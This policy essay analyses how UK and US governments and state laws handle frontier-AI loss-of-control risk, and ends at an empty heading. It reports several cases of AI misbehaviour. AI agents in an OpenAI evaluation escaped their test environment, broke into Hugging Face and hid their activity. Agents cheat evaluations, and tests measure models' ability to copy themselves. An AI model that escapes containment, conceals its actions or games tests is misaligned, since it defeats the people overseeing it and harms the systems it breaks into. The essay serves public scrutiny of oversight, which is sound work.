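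The published tests also suggest that AISI continued its work on loss of control. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, AISI researchers released RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running there. Ministers at the Seoul summit had named unauthorised self-copying as a severe risk a year earlier. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. The researchers concluded that no model they tested yet posed a credible threat of replicating itself. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported that success rates on replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to about 60%. The same report included a survey in which a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support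 or companionship, although the institute had supposedly narrowed its focus to national security.

The institute's leadership moved closer to the intelligence services for a time. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as cementing the national security focus. The December report on replication came out a few months after he arrived, so his appointment doesn't seem to have stopped the institute from publishing work on autonomy.

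AISI's publications are an imperfect guide to its priorities, because it doesn't publish everything it learns about chemical weapons or hacking, and a list of research areas doesn't show how many people work on each. But nothing in the published work suggests that AISI stopped working on loss of control when it removed "safety" from its name.

### October 2026: loss of control reaches a cyber bill

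Ministers took up the subject later than their scientists did. In the summer of 2026, during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environment, hacked into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide their activity, as Rough recounts. On 22 September Andy Burnham, who had become Prime Minister in July, told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He offered as a model the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small working groups agreed principles for each country to apply at home.

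The Cabinet Office announced the first domestic measures on 12 October in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most concrete measure concerned ordinary cyber defence. Two pilots using frontier AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and officials would extend the programme. The government also promised to explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before Parliament, and the wider regime around it to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from AI risks, explicitly including loss of control.

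Loss of control had therefore become something a government bill might have to deal with. In the release, however, the government said only that it would "explore" changes to the Bill and "look at" how near misses could be identified and reported. The details were still to be settled with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators.

The Bill is also an awkward place for the subject, because it regulates the organisations an AI system might damage. It toughens security rules for health, energy and water services, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and requires all of these organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If the agent in the earlier database example had broken into a water company's server, the company would have to report a serious attack. Nothing in the October measures would make the model's developer report anything, even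 if its staff had seen the same behaviour in testing a month before. A duty to report near misses might change that if it covered developers. The Cabinet Office's mention of operators who would "need to deliver" the measures suggests that it was thinking at least partly of hospitals and utilities.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ that advises on computer security, and AISI also began work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread wider than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. The work would address a weakness in British emergency planning. The National Risk Register, the government's public catalogue of possible emergencies, first included AI in August 2023, but as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running pressure. Acute risks, such as a pandemic or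 a power grid failure, get their own scenarios with estimates of likelihood and impact. The Cabinet Office later moved chronic risks, including AI, into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, published in July 2025. The register had acute scenarios for cyberattacks, but neither the 2023 edition nor the January 2025 edition had one for an AI system that nobody could stop.

On 24 October, four days before the Budget, the government announced an extra £120 million for AISI and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. By its own account, AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and a budget of about £66 million a year. That budget was roughly eight times that of its US counterpart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.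 The extra £120 million would nearly double AISI's annual budget if spent over two years, but would raise it by less than half if spent over four.

The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to detect and track biological threats. This would help against an engineered virus whether or not an AI model had helped someone design it, and presumably against a natural one too. The laboratory is therefore a good purchase for a government unsure how dangerous frontier models are, and funding it is only weak evidence that the government thinks they are very dangerous. Downing Street later said the Budget included a total of £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. If that total includes AISI's £120 million, about three-quarters of the money is for other work.

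### The committee's ten gaps

The day after the October measures, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. They then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that the companies applied different thresholds and judged for themselves whether their systems met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

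The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report calls AISI's work "invaluable" and identifies ten gaps in the arrangements around it. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as opposition politics. The table compares the gaps with what the government offered on 12 October and in the Prime Minister's statement of 30 November.

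| Gap identified by the committee | Government announcements of 12 October and 30 November |
|---|---|
| Definitions of unacceptable harm, and risk thresholds | Four broad principles, without thresholds |
| Statutory powers of access to models | No legal power; AISI offers to evaluate models |
| Independent verification of safety claims | A principle for international agreement; support for verification work, with details to follow |
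| Controls on training, internal use and containment | Nothing specific |
| Safety evidence before release | An appeal to companies not to release systems they cannot control |
| Mandatory incident reporting | 24-hour reporting of serious attacks on essential services; near-miss reporting under study |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Nothing specific |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Nothing specific |
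| Liability and redress | Nothing specific |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing specific |

The eighth gap is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once people have copied such a model widely, its developer can't reliably recall it.

In practice, AISI needs access to models before it can test them. Companies agreed at Bletchley to submit new models, but by May 2024 Politico was reporting that the institute had been unable to examine some of them before release, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the next government to name developers that held models back. The problem seems to have recurred in September 2026, when Anthropic had reportedly withheld its latest model from the institute, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new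 AI defence partnership with US*.

Three weeks later Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". He didn't name the models, so they may or may not have included Anthropic's. His mention of the US Government suggests that getting access took some diplomacy. The committee wants to require developers of designated high-risk systems to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". Evaluators would learn much less from a week with a heavily filtered version of a model than from a month with the version that the developer's own staff use. Under the committee's proposal, a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

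The committee wants a legal duty to report incidents, including near misses. The most useful warnings about loss of control are likely to come from inside the companies, when an agent does something nobody asked for during training or testing and an engineer shuts it down. Reporting by hospitals and water companies would miss such events, because no outsider sees them and there is no victim to complain. The committee linked reporting to whistleblowing for the same reason. According to the Society for Computers & Law, former employees described contractual restrictions and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

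A new regulator, separate from AISI, would have the power to pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Its power over training and testing matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an evaluation, when a regulator that could only block releases could not have intervened. Keeping the regulator separate presumably protects AISI, whose scientists rely on companies' willingness to talk to them. Under the committee's scheme, AISI would supply the evidence, ministers answerable to Parliament would decide how much risk to accept, and the regulator would enforce the decision.

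Ministers already have one related power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content. They had not used it by mid-October, according to Rough.

### The letter of 29 November

On the last weekend of November, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the pace of AI development. He read parts of the letter aloud on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees, and AISI posted the letter that day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

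The directors pointed out that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence the practice was accelerating. De Zoete and Burnikell called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether it would end in recursive self-improvement. *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, by Lynch and Corbett, quotes their conclusion. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially significant harm as a result.

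That is a twice-hedged claim about what could happen, and De Zoete and Burnikell gave no date or probability in the passages that Burnham read out. They were firmer about current safety techniques, saying that these had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Someone quite optimistic about AI could accept the second point, because it is about missing evidence.

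AISI's tests give the warning some support. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks a model could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. Doubling every eight months means an eightfold increase in two years, while doubling every five months means about a 28-fold increase. However, these figures measure only hacking ability in test conditions. The letter's claim depends just as much on the progress of oversight, for which nobody has published a comparable trend.

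Burnham kept the directors' caveat when he spoke to MPs, but 10 Downing Street's press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, omitted the phrase "highly uncertain" and quoted him warning that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point".

### The attack on the pensions ministry and the Manchester Compact

The letter arrived a few days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits. The government took some services offline, but Lynch and Corbett reported that payments continued and that there was no evidence the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he also said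 the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no breakdown. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI.

The public heard about the attack and the letter as one story, but they are evidence of different things. If people used AI tools to attack the ministry, that was misuse, and better passwords, faster patching and good policing are sensible responses. Those measures would do little about companies that automate their own research faster than they learn to supervise it. Still, the attack probably did more than the letter to get loss of control onto front pages. Burnham had come to office with domestic priorities, and AI had looked "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He admitted to MPs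 that he'd had to be persuaded to give AI a Cabinet minister.

On 30 November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The committee gives AI a regular place at the centre of government and makes it harder for one department to let the subject drop, although the next prime minister could quickly abolish it. He ordered an investigation of the attack and asked for a review of its lessons and a check of every department's cyber defences. In response to the attack, the government also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which as drafted did not clearly cover the ministry that had been attacked. It promised an amendment committing the government to review whether government services should come under the new rules.

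Burnham's main international proposal is a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes G20 leaders will agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. He named four "guardrails": AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in; developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. AISI was due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

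The middle two are specific enough to become rules, and they closely match gaps that the Commons committee had found in British law twelve days earlier. Burnham was asking other G20 members to agree to incident reporting and independent checks that his own government did not require of AI developers. Britain would find such a law easier to recommend if it already had one, though Burnham could reasonably say that a common standard would work better than a British one. The committee had also insisted that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home. The other G20 members may not want an agreement. In September Donald Trump had dismissed the need for guardrails other than a strong president.

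### The case for voluntary access

No British body can require a developer to submit a frontier model for testing, or block its release because of what it can do. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* reported in September 2026 that AISI has no statutory power and that regulators can't test systems before release or block their release. It also found that existing laws apply mainly when AI is deployed, which leaves more responsibility with users than with designers.

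Ministers defend the arrangement partly on results. Kyle told Parliament in 2025 that AISI's testing was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with frontier companies. This defence has some merit, since a small team of scientists working with a company's engineers may learn things that a lawyer with a statutory notice would never think to ask for, and AISI built a good reputation without any powers. Narayan said on 12 October that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would also look to British science, technology and institutions. He asked companies to listen when their scientists warned of danger, and told them not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks.

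Economic growth is another reason, which critics tend to state more bluntly than ministers do. In a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), a peer said that Britain feared impeding growth and argued that regulation had damaged innovation in Europe. The peer noted that the government was nonetheless legislating on cybersecurity while hesitating over AI safety. The location of the leading developers also supports the government's case. The Commons committee itself acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A British regulator could probably keep a product off the British market, but it would have little control over a training run in Texas, and a company might respond to strict rules by releasing its products in Britain last.

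The committee answered most of this. It argued that businesses and the public won't adopt technology they don't trust, so safeguards would help growth. It agreed that cooperation between AISI and companies had worked so far and said it should continue. But cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that a company discloses an incident, or that anyone acts when the company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe. I have found no reply to that last point in ministers' statements.

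That disagreement is the most important case, because a voluntary system works well until the two sides reach different conclusions about a valuable product.

Both main parties have also previously accepted binding rules in principle. In February 2024 the Conservative government said it would consider binding requirements for companies with the most powerful systems, since voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk", according to Computer Weekly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the same handful of companies, and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. In February 2025 Kyle told The Times that he would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, as Transformer reported. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that even OpenAI now argues for mandatory safety requirements on frontier companies, and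 notes that the richest developers can most easily afford to comply.

None of this had produced a government bill on frontier AI by the start of December 2026. The only legislation mentioned in Downing Street's account of the 30 November statement is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A backbencher's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill was before Parliament, the latest in a series of private members' bills on AI, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. Such bills rarely become law without government support. The Commons committee had asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and for ministers to publish their G20 objectives within three months. By convention, the government answers a select committee within two months, so its reply is due in mid-January 2027.

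## The United States federal government: "demonstrable risks" and a new label

For almost fifteen months, frontier developers in the United States had a legal duty to give the government safety information, a requirement the Commons committee now wants for Britain. President Joe Biden created the duty by executive order on 30 October 2023, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets officials demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report on the training run, the security of the finished model and the results of its safety tests.

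Biden also warned in the order that a powerful model might carry out cyberattacks automatically, evade human control through deception, or help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Other parts of the order dealt with privacy, jobs and discrimination in housing. The order gave nobody the power to block a model's release, and a president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders at will. Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

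The US AI Safety Institute continued to operate after the order ended. The Commerce Department had set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that mostly develops measurements and voluntary standards. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their models. According to NIST, the institute's early work included a joint test with Britain's institute before a model's release and a second draft of guidelines on misuse.

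### Six tasks for a renamed centre

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticised "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and gave the centre six tasks. The table shows how far each task allows for work on loss of control.

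| Task | Whose systems | Room for work on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Write security guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Any | Yes, if officials treat a misbehaving agent as a security problem |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate national security risks | Any | Depends on the meaning of "demonstrable risks" |
| Assess capabilities, the adoption of foreign systems and international competition | American and foreign | Indirect, through measures of general capability |
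| Look for security flaws, foreign influence and "covert, malicious behavior" | Adversaries' | Yes, but not for American models |
| Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Any | Yes, though the public may never see the results |
| Resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments | None | None |

CAISI's mandate mentions hidden bad behaviour by a model only as something an adversary might have planted. A Chinese model that concealed its actions from its users would clearly fall within that mandate. If an American model did the same because of a training failure, staff would have to justify the work on other grounds.

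The instruction to resist foreign regulation also gives the centre a conflict of interest. If its scientists found an American model dangerous, another government could cite their results as a reason to regulate it, yet CAISI is supposed to argue against unnecessary foreign rules. The administration has made a similar case against US state laws.

Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These are only examples, so officials can add to them. "Demonstrable" is harder to interpret, but the more sensible reading is that a test can demonstrate the danger. On that reading, CAISI could study whether a model can copy itself or disable its monitoring, as AISI was already doing. If "demonstrable" instead meant that the harm had already happened, it would have excluded loss of control in June 2025, but it would probably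 also have excluded AI-assisted chemical weapons, which are on Lutnick's list.

Still, all three examples are things that human attackers do, and an official who wanted to stay out of trouble could read the list as covering only misuse. Lutnick left out evasion of human control, which Biden had named, probably deliberately, since the danger was well known by then. A court is unlikely to settle what the list covers, because the mandate is a ministerial announcement that Lutnick or a successor could quickly rewrite.

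The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the announcement as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. This was about right for testing in biology, chemistry and hacking.

### The Action Plan and the tests

The White House gave CAISI more work a month later in its AI Action Plan. Most of the plan is about moving faster, through fewer rules, quicker permits for data centres, and exports of American technology. But a short section on frontier models says the most powerful systems may soon pose new national security risks, again giving cyberattacks and weapons as examples. It puts CAISI in charge of evaluating these risks with developers.

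A less noticed part of the plan proposes research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control and robustness against attack. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead it with CAISI's help. A government worried about loss of control would fund the same subjects, but the plan's stated reason is that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict.

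The plan includes 17 tasks for the centre, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*, an unofficial reference page. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, summarises them as recruiting experts, building evaluations and standards, monitoring the field, and passing on the findings. It adds that the plan recommends these tasks but does not legally require agencies to carry them out.

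CAISI's best-documented work with American companies concerns security. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) reports that the centre and AISI had found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies had publicly described the resulting fixes. This is a real achievement for a voluntary arrangement, but companies have every reason to welcome such findings, because security flaws harm their customers and cost little to fix. A finding that a model was too dangerous to sell would test the relationship much more.

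Most of the model assessments that CAISI publishes under its own name are of Chinese systems. In 2025 it evaluated several DeepSeek models. The most secure of them obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American comparison models. NIST also lists an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. All of these models are open-weight, so CAISI could test them and publish the results without anyone's permission. It needs developers' consent to test unreleased American models, and those tests may have produced findings it can't reveal. The public record therefore probably overstates how much of its work concerns Chinese models.

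Some of CAISI's work comes close to loss of control without using the term. In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* described how AI agents cheat in evaluations and how CAISI staff had built AI tools that read through test records to catch them. An agent cheats when it gets a good score in a way the testers did not intend, for example by looking up the answer to a hacking exercise instead of solving it. CAISI treats this as a measurement problem, and it is one, because cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. But it is also a small, harmless case of misalignment, because the agent satisfies the scoring system while defeating the purpose of the test. Treating cheating as a measurement problem allowed staff to study it without anyone having to decide whether misalignment was a "demonstrable risk".

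The government's role as a customer may also help. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, CAISI supports evaluations of AI that federal offices are considering buying. A company that wants federal contracts has a commercial reason to cooperate, although it can decide the contracts aren't worth the trouble.

### What the centre costs and who could see Mythos

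Published figures for CAISI's budget differ widely because they cover different things. The Associated Press (2026) gave about $10 million a year, which matches what Congress appropriated directly for the financial year 2026. The Institute for Progress adds a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million a year. The President requested $27 million for CAISI for 2027, within a larger request of $173 million for NIST's work on measurement and standards for emerging technologies. Quoting the $173 million as CAISI's budget overstates the request for the centre more than sixfold, and Congress need not grant that request.

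AISI's £66 million comes to about $83 million at the exchange rate used in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The American centre's appropriation is an eighth of that, or a little under a fifth with the loan. The extra money Britain has promised AISI will widen the gap unless Congress substantially increases the American centre's funding.

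The Institute for Progress also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of government spending. That looks too high. Britain's government spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government roughly $7 trillion, so AISI's £66 million is equivalent to about $350 million. Even that is more than twenty times what the centre has.

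The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for 43 people, less than half of AISI's technical staff, and leave nothing for computing. The think tank estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything in the Action Plan, or $26 million for a minimal version with little research on competition abroad and little contact with industry. The President's request would just cover the minimal version.

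Some tests need equipment that the centre would have to build. To examine a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, evaluators may have to hold a copy on their own machines, and that copy would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a highly secure cluster of 128 to 512 advanced chips. The cluster would be far smaller than one of xAI's data centres, which has 200,000 chips, but the security would make it expensive. The enlarged centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up.

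The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in spring 2026 showed these limits in practice. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to the Institute for Progress, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called an impromptu meeting of bank chiefs. Weeks after the release, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend power grids, water systems and other essential services, still had no access to Mythos.

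An agency in CISA's position needs to know which flaws a new model can find so that it can tell utilities what to repair first. Yet some officials elsewhere in the government could use the model while those responsible for infrastructure had to wait. The government was unprepared for this hazard even though cybersecurity was the first example on Lutnick's list and, according to the think tank, experts had been warning about this threshold for more than a year.

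### After the break-in at Hugging Face

NIST was working on AI incidents before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Action Plan had called for NIST to add AI to the procedures that organisations follow after a cyberattack, and in May NIST held a workshop with more than 400 participants. Raunak and Cihon's slides for the workshop, *AI Incident Management* (2026), quoted the plan's reason for this, which was to limit the damage to critical services "if systems fail". That phrase doesn't describe the July break-in, because the agents succeeded at something nobody had asked them to do.

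In October NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices that fit the July case much better. The practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's controls or human oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers should watch for unexpected activity during training and evaluation, shut it down, and confirm that they have contained the agents before letting them resume work. Developers should also notify the government.

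Officials presented these practices as a result of the Action Plan, and the break-in was not their only cause. But the plan's passage on incidents did not single out training or evaluation, where OpenAI's agents had escaped. Given the order of events, the break-in seems to have turned a general project on AI failures into specific advice about AI systems that get out of control.

It also gives a practical answer to the question about "such as". The centre is now working on loss of control under an unchanged mandate, and nobody seems to have told it to stop. However, it took up the subject as part of its task of writing security guidelines, not its task of evaluating risks. It is much less clear whether the centre also tests American models for such behaviour before release.

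The American practices cover AI developers, which the British measures of October 2026 mostly did not. But Britain will legally require its water companies to report attacks, whereas NIST can only ask developers to report what their agents do.

NIST plans to revise its main guide to handling computer security incidents and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Workshop participants warned that attacks and agent failures could unfold faster than people can respond. A group on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents will advise the agency. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also lists sharing incident information between organisations as future work. Companies can be slow to share this information voluntarily, because the first to admit an incident is embarrassed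 while its competitors learn from it.

### The accord, the Force and the President's view of guardrails

The break-in also influenced what companies promised the President. On 29 September 2026 Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders at the White House, where executives signed a voluntary accord. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. They also promised to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

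The promise about hacking closely fits the Hugging Face case. The auditors' question is also much broader than CAISI's three examples, because answering it could reveal misalignment as well as misuse. But what an audit finds depends heavily on details that a voluntary promise can leave open. If the company chooses and pays the auditor and shows them only the finished product, they would probably miss what happened during training. The accord also gives no official the authority to act if an audit finds a problem.

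Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The government's model testers work in the Commerce Department, which none of the four runs.

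Trump said the Force's purpose was to keep America ahead, and that it would be in contact with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and companies, among others. He did not mention evaluating models or preventing a loss of control. A body this close to the President could still settle disputes between agencies, such as who gets access to the next model like Mythos. It could also put winning the race ahead of the testers' warnings. Its first real disagreement over a model will be better evidence of how it works than its announcement.

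In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and he has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax". Yet he endorsed an accord about unintended hacking that same month, his officials wrote advice on containing agents, and the United States and China agreed on a hotline for AI incidents. One explanation is that he objects to binding rules and the people who call for them, but minds much less when companies and technical agencies take precautions. If so, the government could still do useful work that doesn't require him to overrule a large American company.

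The White House has also suggested that it has issued orders on the subject. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of a government site on the President's AI policy, mentions executive orders ranging from "clearing barriers" in January 2025 to "frontier security in 2026". The three orders it then describes concern scientific research, data centres and exports.

### "Super Intelligence" by search and replace

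Hours after the lunch on 29 September, Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*. The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". Trump had begun promoting the new term a week earlier at the United Nations, where he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

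NIST complied quickly. By the afternoon of 30 September, it had renamed a nine-year-old topic page *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn.

In November, the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* still consisted of Lutnick's six tasks. NIST had changed "AI" to "SI" and replaced two mentions of its Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff", but the text was otherwise essentially the same, including the "demonstrable risks" and the three examples. It still referred to the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier, but NIST had not added anything like that to the examples.

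Trump's order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The term therefore includes any spam filter that already counted as AI, while researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. A researcher who counted federal documents containing the phrase would find a huge rise in October 2026, but only because of the new label, so the count would not be evidence about risk.

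The new label appears to serve a political purpose. In the order, Trump wrote of promise and "limitless opportunities", and the Hindustan Times described the change as an attempt to improve the public's view of a technology that many Americans blame for high electricity prices and lost jobs. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails. A grander name could also be meant to prepare the public for dangerous systems, but that is unlikely here because Trump called the warnings a hoax.

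The new term could still gain some legal substance. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition that reflects the abilities of today's frontier systems. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, welcomed the term on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, but asked the government to stop using it for ordinary algorithms. He would reserve it for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. If Congress adopted a definition like that, federal law would have a separate category for the most capable systems. The definition would only make the label more precise, however, unless legislators also attached duties to that category.

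### The argument for a narrow mandate

The administration wants a narrow mandate mainly because it thinks broad ones are easy to abuse. Lutnick thinks that officials used safety to justify restrictions on speech and business, and a short list of weapons and cyber threats leaves little room for that. Trump has also made winning the AI race against China a national security priority, which makes delay itself look dangerous. The short list also has practical advantages, though officials have not emphasised them. A centre with money for about forty specialists can't study everything, and companies will take its results more seriously if other scientists can repeat the tests.

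Critics reply that some dangers will be hard to study quickly once they become obvious. A 2025 proposal by a policy fellow at the Federation of American Scientists calls for an explicit mandate on large-scale risks. Government testers would check models for dangerous knowledge, deception and power-seeking, and could take urgent warnings straight to the President. The proposal would cost $67 million to $155 million a year. It argues that even people who doubt a particular danger often support better tests for it, because a good test could show that they were right.

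This reply is persuasive about testing but less so about the mandate. In the Mythos episode, the government was unprepared for a danger already at the top of its list, which suggests that the shortage of people and access mattered more than the mandate's wording. Adding a line about loss of control would achieve little if the same forty people had to cover it. But the wording may affect which specialists the centre hires, and a team never asked to look for deception is less likely to recognise it.

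The Federation also proposes that the White House study whether a federal body should have the power to demand incident reports and issue subpoenas, much as the National Transportation Safety Board does after a plane crash. Under the voluntary practices of October 2026, AI developers can still choose whether to tell the federal government about a break-in.

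## California, New York and Illinois: catastrophe defined in state law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required developers to report some kinds of AI incident to the state within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators in all three states had to decide how bad an outcome must be, and what part a model must have played in it, for it to count as a catastrophe.

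### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties and certain kinds of damage above $500 million. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year.

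Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which was in effect an argument for regulating AI according to its use.

A year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as the country's first frontier safety law. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The new law kept the computing threshold but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, leaving companies to decide whether to release a model.

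### Who has to do what

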